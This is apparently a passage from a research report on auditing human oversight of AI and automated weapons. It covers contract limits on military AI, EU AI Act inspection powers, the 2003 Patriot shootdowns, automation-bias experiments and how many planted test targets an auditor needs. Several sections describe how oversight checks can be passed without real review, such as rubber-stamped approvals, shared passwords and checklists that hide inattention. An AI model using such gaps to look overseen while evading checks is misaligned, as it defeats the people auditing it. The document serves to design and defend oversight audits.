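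An AI supplier cannot tell from its log whether a person considered a drone strike before it happened, because any human decision comes after the model has answered, on a screen that the supplier does not run. The same log could come from three very different cases. An officer may have studied the live video for 40 seconds, checked that no civilians were nearby and ordered the strike. An operator who had already approved 60 strikes that day may have pressed "confirm" without looking. Or someone may have connected the model's answers directly to the drone's controls, so that no operator was involved.

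The pattern of requests might give the investigator some hints. If an account sends 600 pictures a minute, the requests are automated, but an army might sensibly let software sort pictures at that speed and have an officer choose targets from the results an hour later. Long gaps between requests wouldn't prove that a person is involved, since a slow system can be fully automatic.

OpenAI's classifiers can catch a user who types that a drone is about to attack without approval. But a military engineer would have no reason to write that, because the software only needs the position of the target truck. If the contract allows the model to help people choose targets but forbids it to direct weapons independently, the permitted and forbidden requests may be identically worded, so the classifiers may be unable to tell them apart.

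To find out whether a person made the decision, the investigator would have to match the supplier's log with the customer's records of what the operator saw and did. The customer's records would be more trustworthy if they were tamper-evident, meaning that any later change could be detected. A supplier cannot create these records by itself, even if it hosts the model, because it does not run the operator's screen.

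### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has a strong argument that an elected government should decide how its forces fight. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a defence budget, but neither can remove Anthropic's board. A company also lacks the secret intelligence that might justify an unusual operation. If every supplier wrote its own rules, commanders would have to keep track of many licence agreements during combat. Other companies could also set limits that supporters of Anthropic's two limits might reject. For example, a supplier that disapproved of an alliance could forbid the use of its software to defend an ally.

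Amodei accepts much of this, writing that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors. His narrower claim was that the company that trained the model knows best where it fails. Similarly, a ladder manufacturer can print a weight limit without trying to run the building site. The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, where he objected to unreliability, but less well for surveillance, where his main objection was about liberty and a better model would not remove it.

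A contract that permits "all lawful uses" gives elected legislators less of a role than it seems to. No American statute generally forbids weapons that select their own targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them, so the contract leaves limits on such weapons largely to the customer. An act of Congress would be better for anyone who wants elected representatives to decide, because it would bind every supplier and every defense secretary.

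Critics of supplier conditions can also point out that a contract term protects no one if nobody can check compliance. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare came close to being such a term, because the company could not see a breach and the people at risk from a drone would never have heard of the contract. Such a ban may even do harm if it reassures the public and the company's staff that somebody is monitoring compliance.

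That objection goes a little too far. Officials obey many rules that nobody monitors, particularly when a government lawyer can read them. A written limit also gives a worried engineer inside the military something definite to report, and gives a court something to apply if the report becomes public. The Pentagon evidently thought the wording had some effect, since it tried hard to remove it. But all of this depends on insiders being willing to speak up, and Unit 8200's use of Azure had reportedly gone on for years before sources spoke to The Guardian.

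The government's position has the same weakness. If the department promises not to use AI in weapons without human involvement, the public can't check that promise any better than Anthropic could. The argument about elected authority settles who should write the rule, but it doesn't address who should have access to the logs.

One compromise would let a supplier check how the military uses its model but not switch it off during an operation, which would answer Hegseth's complaint about a veto. The military would keep the model and the records on its own network. Each month, the contract would let a few of the supplier's cleared staff examine a random sample of requests and refer anything suspicious to the Pentagon's inspector general, who could then ask for the operator's records. The supplier would learn whether the military was using its model to pick targets, which Anthropic could not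 learn, and someone with access to both the requests and the operator's records could look for the human decision. However, the defense secretary would have to agree to the clause and can block some of the inspector general's audits.

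## The EU AI Act: inspecting human oversight in civilian systems

An AI company that wants to know how a customer uses its model has to negotiate for access. The EU's AI Act gives public authorities that access by law, to both the maker and the user, for as long as the system is in service. But the Act doesn't cover weapons, and its human oversight duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or act as safety components in lifts and medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

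### Military and civilian versions of one product

Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" matters to companies with both military and civilian customers. For example, if a firm sells the same software for picking out people in drone video to a border agency and an army, the Act covers only the border agency's copy, and the firm has to meet the rules for high-risk systems for that copy.

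Under Recital 24 in the Act's preamble, the Act applies if the border agency borrows the army's copy of the system for its own patrols, and the agency must make sure the copy complies. The Act does not apply if the army takes over a civilian copy for military work.

An inspector who examines the border version could learn how the firm trained the recognition model and how often the model makes mistakes. Both facts would also apply to the army's copy. She still couldn't ask the army how its operators work with the software, and confidentiality rules limit what she may pass on. She couldn't inspect the hypothetical loitering munition from the earlier sections at all.

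### Duties on providers and deployers

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design and build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, a requirement that an on-screen warning might satisfy even if nobody reads it.

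Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people spot risks and monitor how the system performs, but for most systems the Act doesn't list what they must contain.

Deployers are mainly responsible for control while a system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the authorities.

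Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after the sale, some of it from deployers, and to check whether the system still complies. A European defence grant puts no such duty on the companies that developed a weapon. But Article 72 monitoring does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces, so the provider of a police system may know little about how officers use it.

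### What an inspector may demand

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products on sale are safe and lawful, enforce most of these rules. The Act extends the EU's general regulation on product inspections to AI systems and their deployers. That regulation allows unannounced visits, which suit a check on human control much better than the 60 days' notice that American arms inspectors give, because managers have no time to retrain staff before the inspector arrives.

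The European Commission's *Article 74* adds powers specific to AI. Where their work requires it, authorities get full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets used for training and testing, remotely if necessary. To obtain source code, an authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and have found the documents, data and tests insufficient.

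Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can request these records through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were violated, Article 77 lets these bodies ask the authority to organise a test of the system "through technical means". It is less clear whether such a test may include the people who work with the system.

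### Two people for one face

Article 14(5) contains the Act's strictest oversight rule, which applies to remote biometric identification, meaning recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity.

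*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes an overseer as someone who can intervene but whose involvement is not necessary for each decision. The two-person rule differs from ordinary oversight because it makes both people necessary for each decision, which also gives an inspector a definite event to look for.

In a hypothetical case where data protection law allows it, a football club scans 30,000 visitors at its gates for 400 people whom courts have banned from games. The software wrongly matches one visitor in 1,000, which produces about 30 false matches per game. If five banned fans turn up and the software finds them all, the guards see about 35 matches, of which about 30 are wrong.

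Suppose each guard confirms one false match in five. If the two judge independently, both confirm one in 25, and the club turns away about one innocent visitor per game. If the second guard copies the first, the club turns away six. The benefit of a second person therefore depends on whether the two check "separately", which is the hardest part of the rule to verify.

The preamble makes this no easier. Under the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. It could also be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically, so on a lenient reading, two clicks from two accounts would meet the requirement.

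For these systems, the Act lists the minimum contents of a log: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to each match, and who took part in the verification. It doesn't expressly require the log to show what each person decided, how long they looked, or whether the second person could see the first person's answer.

If the club records the guards' decisions anyway, an inspector can see how often they disagree. Two independent guards with those error rates would disagree on about 32% of the false matches, or roughly ten per game. The chance of no disagreement in 30 false matches would be about one in 100,000. Full agreement could also come from two excellent guards. But the log has to include the pictures behind the matches, so the inspector can ask a specialist to compare them with the database again. If most of the matches plainly paired different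 people and both guards confirmed them, she has good evidence that neither guard was really checking.

| Source | What the inspector could learn | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which accounts handled each match and, if the club records it, what each guard decided and when | Whether two people used the two accounts, and whether either looked at the picture |
| Staffing records | Who was on shift, what training they had, how many gates each covered | Whether a guard felt free to reject a match |
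| Interviews | How guards divide the work, and whether supervisors press them to keep the queue moving | How candid the answers are, and what anyone was thinking during one check weeks ago |
| Live test | Whether guards catch planted false matches, and whether the stop button works | How the same guards behave when nobody is testing them |

The sources are more useful together. If the roster lists one guard at gate C but the log has two confirmations there, that suggests a shared password. Or suppose the guards reject 18 of 20 false matches that the inspector plants, but the specialist finds 120 false matches in the previous month's logs, of which the same guards stopped only 40. The guards evidently know how to reject false matches but usually don't, so more training would be the wrong remedy.

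The inspector has to come before the club deletes its records. By April, it may already have deleted everything from before October, and privacy law may require it to delete recorded faces sooner.

Fines for breaking these duties run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Authorities can also restrict the system or take it off the market. The provider must supply measures that ensure two-person confirmation, and the club must follow the instructions. An inspector can therefore act against the provider if the software lets one account confirm twice, or against the club if two guards share a password against the instructions.

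### Exceptions for police and borders

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The reason is clear when a child is missing and a small police station has only one officer on duty at night. But the Act doesn't limit the exception to emergencies, and a national parliament could exempt a whole police force. Two people might then have to check the software's match before a misidentified fan is turned away from a game, while only one might check it before a suspect is arrested.

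Police still have some other duties when they search recorded footage for a face. To look for a particular suspect, they generally need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They don't need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the offence. They may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the software's output. They must document each use in the police file, show that record to the supervisory authorities on request, and report every year on their use of the software.

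These files could show an inspector that an officer was involved in each case, but they need not show that the officer compared the faces carefully, and police may withhold sensitive operational data. The supervisor is at least independent of the police, because member states must appoint their data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. Each member state decides how far its authorities can be fined, so the police might not be fined for a breach.

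### Inspection powers before the duties

Under the original Act, most rules for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It did not change the wording of the rules on oversight, logs, deployers and national inspectors.

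| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Inspection powers in Article 74 | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight, logging and deployer duties for listed uses, including hiring and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Duties for other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

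National inspectors therefore have powers to check compliance with duties that do not yet apply. The rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk have also been delayed.

The treatment of older systems could leave a longer gap, because it depends on when the first unit of a model went on the market. If a provider sold one face recognition system in November 2027, the football club could buy an identical one in 2029 without having to carry out the two-person check. A provider might then avoid improving the guards' screen, because a significant design change would bring all the duties into force. Inspectors would have to decide whether a change was significant, much as the Pentagon's reviewers must judge whether an update is "substantial".

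The authorities have begun to use other parts of the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 to providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the affair as the law's first enforcement test. None of these requests concerned whether a deployer's staff were overseeing a high-risk system.

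The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office detailed inspection powers over AI systems, mainly where one company made both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. They have five years from the end of an infringement to act, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months, so an early preservation order could decide a case. These powers don't extend to an unrelated organisation that only uses the system. The football club would remain the national authority's responsibility even if the AI Office supervised its supplier.

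### Checking documents or decisions

Inspectors will need a way to decide whether oversight is "effective", but the official technical standards that would help them are late. The Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management. The most relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, is meant to put the rules on logging, transparency and human oversight into practice, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains.

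The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave guidance on the requirements for later. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, a company can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer. Guidance on monitoring after sale is due by September 2027.

Researchers have proposed ways to check compliance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that the system records its actions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions to ask about hiring software, such as who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it happens and whether the overseers have had adequate training.

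The football club has a stop button, a training certificate for each guard and a log with two names beside every face, so it could pass most of these checks even if its guards never rejected a match. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, warn that checklists may assume compliance without ensuring that oversight works. They add that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that logs can satisfy the duty to record without showing that effective oversight was possible.

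Better documents would help a little. Companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article recommends documenting who the reviewer is, what authority they have to decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Companies would find it much harder to fake records of actual interventions than to draw up a chart.

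Langer and colleagues propose combining checklists with experiments. If a checklist leaves the result unclear, testers would watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs. The researchers admit that such tests are expensive, need trained researchers and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

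The proposed trigger has a weakness, because rubber-stamping can produce a checklist that shows no problems. A low rejection rate would be a better reason to test. If the provider's data imply 30 false matches per game and the guards reject only two, an inspector has grounds for a closer look before interviewing anyone.

A method from airport security would make the test cheaper to run. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A club could similarly plant false matches throughout the season, and guards wouldn't know which matches were tests. The inspector could see how guards ordinarily perform, which she can't learn from a single visit.

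The inspector would still need a pass mark. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that no ground truth exists for "safe enough", and the Act gives no figure for how many planted faces a guard may miss. The standard on oversight could set one, or at least require systems to log each person's answer and the time taken. The law presumes that a system built to an officially published standard complies, so if the standard is only a checklist, an inspector who finds every box ticked would struggle to prove that nobody was actually overseeing the system.

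## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: an operator present but not in control

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Within two weeks of the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. Both times soldiers were at the controls and had the authority to hold fire, so both crews would probably have passed a checklist inspection for human oversight the day before.

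In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied the shootdowns for the US Army, recalls that the first guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army came to trust it.

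### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was starting its descent to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent the aircraft a "friend or foe" query, which a friendly transponder should answer with a code, and got no reply. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died instantly.

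The RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of which were in place long before the engagement. Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, because they covered types from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq had, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send the encrypted query, but it had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the aircraft overhead.

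The board also thought waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since the computer would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing procedures and rules. They found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

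### The F/A-18

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, which says the operators became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. They took the agreement among three wrong readings as confirmation. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White.

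Hawley's account explains why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile, which the summary did not, and it describes even less of a human decision. After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile where the track had been and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

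The two accounts may describe the same order, since making the launchers ready amounted to firing them. They are harder to reconcile on blame. Central Command, which ran the war, said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a formal reprimand for the director because he did not abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation an example of hindsight bias.

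| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system displayed | An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery | A ballistic missile |
| What the operators could check | The friend-or-foe reply, and headquarters through a radio relay | Reports from other units, which repeated the error |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Neither Hawley nor the Post gives a figure |
| What investigators blamed | Broad classification criteria, loose rules of engagement, training, poor communications, missing codes, the faulty transponder, flight routes | Mistaken reports that reinforced each other; the Army board also faulted the director for not aborting |

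### Requirements the crews met

On paper, the Tornado engagement meets nearly everything a rule on human control would require. Soldiers at the console queried the aircraft and followed their rules of engagement. The Ministry describes them as fully trained and says they launched the missile, which sounds like the "positive action" that the campaign group Article 36 wants. But it does not say which mode the battery was in, so the soldiers may have pressed a button to fire or only not stopped an automatic launch.

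A log of the F/A-18 case would appear to show even stronger human control, because a person with the right authority gave an order and a launch followed. On Hawley's account, however, that person did not know he was authorising an attack.

The crews were qualified, so their training records would also have reassured an inspector, but they had been trained for a narrower job than the one they had to do. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes from the classified Army inquiries, which criticised training by "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had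 atrophied.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could formally have refused to fire, but they would have had to risk their lives on the computer being wrong, and nobody had taught them when it was likely to be. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper. Long, quiet shifts made things worse, and the general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

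For about 20 years, American air and missile defences had been required to be under "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined. Hawley writes that officials considered the requirement met even if there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### An accurate machine with dangerous alarms

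The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success": Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties. But it also fired on two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, so Patriot wrongly fired on about one sortie in 20,000 (0.005%). Even at that low rate, two of the eleven American engagements (18%) were attacks on friendly aircraft. The error rate per detection is unknown, because batteries did not detect every flight and several could detect the same one.

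It was fairly reasonable for an operator to trust such a machine about any given aircraft. But almost everything in the sky was friendly, so an alarm was much more likely to be wrong than the machine's general accuracy suggested. The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, but it noted that a largely automatic system made sense against heavy missile attacks.

More human control also had a drawback. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because units often have too little time to ask before a ballistic missile hits. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came after the restriction.

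The Army later added checks to the chain of command and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script. The Navy had a similar incident in December 2024, when the USS Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. The investigation found that the ship's commander had low situational awareness, and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

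### Lavender and the 20-second review

The Patriot crews had some excuse, because a missile appeared to be coming at them. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli officers had deferred to an AI system called Lavender when choosing people in Gaza to bomb. He wrote that the system had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a source who said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, said that officers checked at first but at some point came to rely on the system.

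The Israeli military denies this. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives, its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", and analysts have orders to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible because in both, software processes the data first, and they differ on how much vetting followed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter without full access to the military's systems.

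Even a confirmed figure of 20 seconds would not by itself show whether the review was adequate. At that speed, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. A quick final signature might be harmless if an analyst had already spent a day on the same file. But if the officer only checked whether the target was male, ten minutes would have been no better than 20 seconds. An auditor would want to know who had opened the underlying intelligence on each person, and when.

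### Experiments on automation bias

In an experiment, unlike in a war, researchers know which advice was wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

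Participants switched in 23% of those rounds. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. A moderate background seems to have made people more deferential. Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, though, because some of the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also scored the task more usefully. For rounds in which participants could verify the answer by eye, they sorted responses by whether the AI's advice was right and whether the participant followed it.

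| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row matters most to an inspector because it estimates the share of the machine's errors that get past the person. A rate of 8% is much better than 18%, but the person would still let through about one wrong target in twelve.

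The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of trials against 4.6%), which is roughly what one would want from an operator. The matched civilians barely distinguished between the two descriptions. The researchers lean toward crediting West Point's training, but nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets knew more about AI from the start and got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, about what guessing would produce on a two-way choice. The researchers adjusted for both differences, though such adjustments are rarely complete. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

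Both experiments may overstate how well operators perform, because participants committed to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first.

On the other hand, volunteers in a survey have little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that found bias in similar conditions found much less of it. A soldier who knows the job may therefore do better than the surveys imply, if the screen shows enough information to judge by.

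Interface design affects the result as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A drone interface with one button for "confirm" and a three-page form for "reject" would probably have the same effect, and an auditor could quickly spot the imbalance. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations can backfire if they are simplistic or too demanding.

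The effect of time pressure is less clear than the Patriot cases suggest. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, reports that earlier studies had mixed results on whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. A rule giving every operator 30 seconds to decide might therefore achieve little by itself.

### Measures an auditor could use

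An auditor can't observe understanding directly, but several records bear on it, provided that nobody can alter them afterwards.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have examined the picture | A long pause may mean that the operator was busy elsewhere |
| Information opened | Whether the operator looked at the evidence behind a recommendation | An open window does not prove that anyone read it |
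| Override rate | Whether the operator ever says no | The right rate depends on how often the machine is wrong |
| Workload | Prompts per hour, systems per operator, hours on shift | A light load can dull attention too |
| Planted wrong targets | The share of known errors that the operator catches | The operator may recognise the tests or reject everything |

Decision times are most informative when compared. If careful operators in a trial always needed at least six seconds to tell a military truck from a grocer's van, a log full of two-second approvals is hard to defend. If an operator spends as long on clear pictures as on blurred ones, they probably aren't examining the pictures.

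Personnel records can help show whether an operator could have refused a target. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight, including training with known-wrong cases and freedom to override without harm to one's career. An auditor could check what happened to the operators who rejected the most targets. If their commander moved them all to less desirable jobs, the other operators will have noticed that refusing can hurt their careers.

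### What a 99% approval rate means

Suppose a log shows that an operator approved 990 of 1,000 recommended targets. At least three different situations would produce that figure.

| | Wrong targets proposed | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate machine, careful operator | 10 | 990 | 0 |
| Accurate machine, inattentive operator | 10 | 980 | 10 |
| Poor machine, inattentive operator | 100 | 891 | 99 |

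In the first case, the operator catches every error. In the other two, the operator rejects 1% of prompts roughly at random, and with the poor machine a tenth of the approved attacks hit the wrong target. The approval rate is 99% in all three cases, so an auditor needs to know which recommendations were wrong to tell them apart. After a real strike, there may be no one who knows.

Operators also find it harder to stay attentive when a machine is accurate. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators also get less practice in rejecting a system's output as the system becomes more accurate.

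A high rate of rejecting a system's outputs does not prove that operators are using good judgment. Kahn and colleagues note that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

### How many planted targets are enough

Planted errors, like the false matches suggested earlier for the football club's guards, are useful when the right answer in real cases is unknown, because the auditor knows the right answer to each test in advance. How much they can establish depends on the number of tests.

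Say an operator wrongly approves a fraction *p* of wrong targets. If the trials are independent, the chance of rejecting all 60 planted ones is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A perfect score on 60 tests therefore supports the claim that the operator approves no more than about 4.9% of wrong targets. Three divided by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this limit.

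| Planted wrong targets, all rejected | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Short tests prove very little, because an operator with the cadets' estimated error rate of 8.3% would pass a ten-target test about 42% of the time. Even a single miss in 60 raises the upper bound on the error rate considerably, to about 7.7%.

The bound applies only to wrong targets, not to all attacks. An operator with a 4.9% error rate would let through about five of the poor machine's 100 wrong targets, but an average of only about 0.5 of the accurate machine's ten. The auditor also has to include right targets in the test, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

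Large samples take time. If an operator sees 60 prompts a day and the auditor plants one wrong target in every 20, it takes 20 working days to reach 60 tests and 100 to reach 300. Planting more would be quicker, but an operator who sees an error every few minutes will be more alert than one who sees one a month. Pooling the results of ten operators is quicker still, but it bounds only their average performance, not that of the weakest operator.

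The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and representative. They are not independent if a tired operator's mistakes come in clusters, or if the crew has learned to recognise the planted pictures. They are representative only if the planted errors resemble the machine's real ones and turn up in ordinary working conditions. Sixty trials with school buses in good light would reveal little about how an operator would handle a green van at dusk. A fair test for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have been a descending friendly aircraft with a dead transponder and a hostile symbol, at 2:48 in the morning. After the war the Defense Science Board recommended training with "unbriefed surprises", which comes close to such a test.

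### From the drill to combat

Even a fair drill differs from combat in ways that a larger sample cannot fix. Operators who suspect a test can reject a doubtful target without danger to themselves, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they would die if they hesitated. A commander who praises caution in training may want speed once losses mount. Hawley adds that routine training does not always build the skills needed in extreme situations, when people most need to step in. Drills could also understate operators' caution, since some will take more care over a real life than a simulated one.

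Users' habits also change. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2018 study found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A test from an operator's first month may therefore be a poor predictor of their behavior in the second year, even if the software has not changed.

The obvious remedy is to plant wrong targets during real operations, but with a live weapon this could kill someone. The F/A-18 was shot down in such a situation, when Patriot fired at a missile that did not exist and the interceptor hit a real plane. The method is safer where hours pass between approval and attack, as with a list of proposed targets, because the auditor can withdraw the planted ones before anyone acts on them. A Patriot crew has one minute, which is too little time for the auditor to do this.

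## Sealed engagement records: a proposal for treaty verification

Decision times, override rates and planted targets help auditors only if they can trust the records. An army can usually find out whether its own logs are genuine, but a rival state can't. Under a treaty, each side would worry that the other was secretly preparing better weapons.

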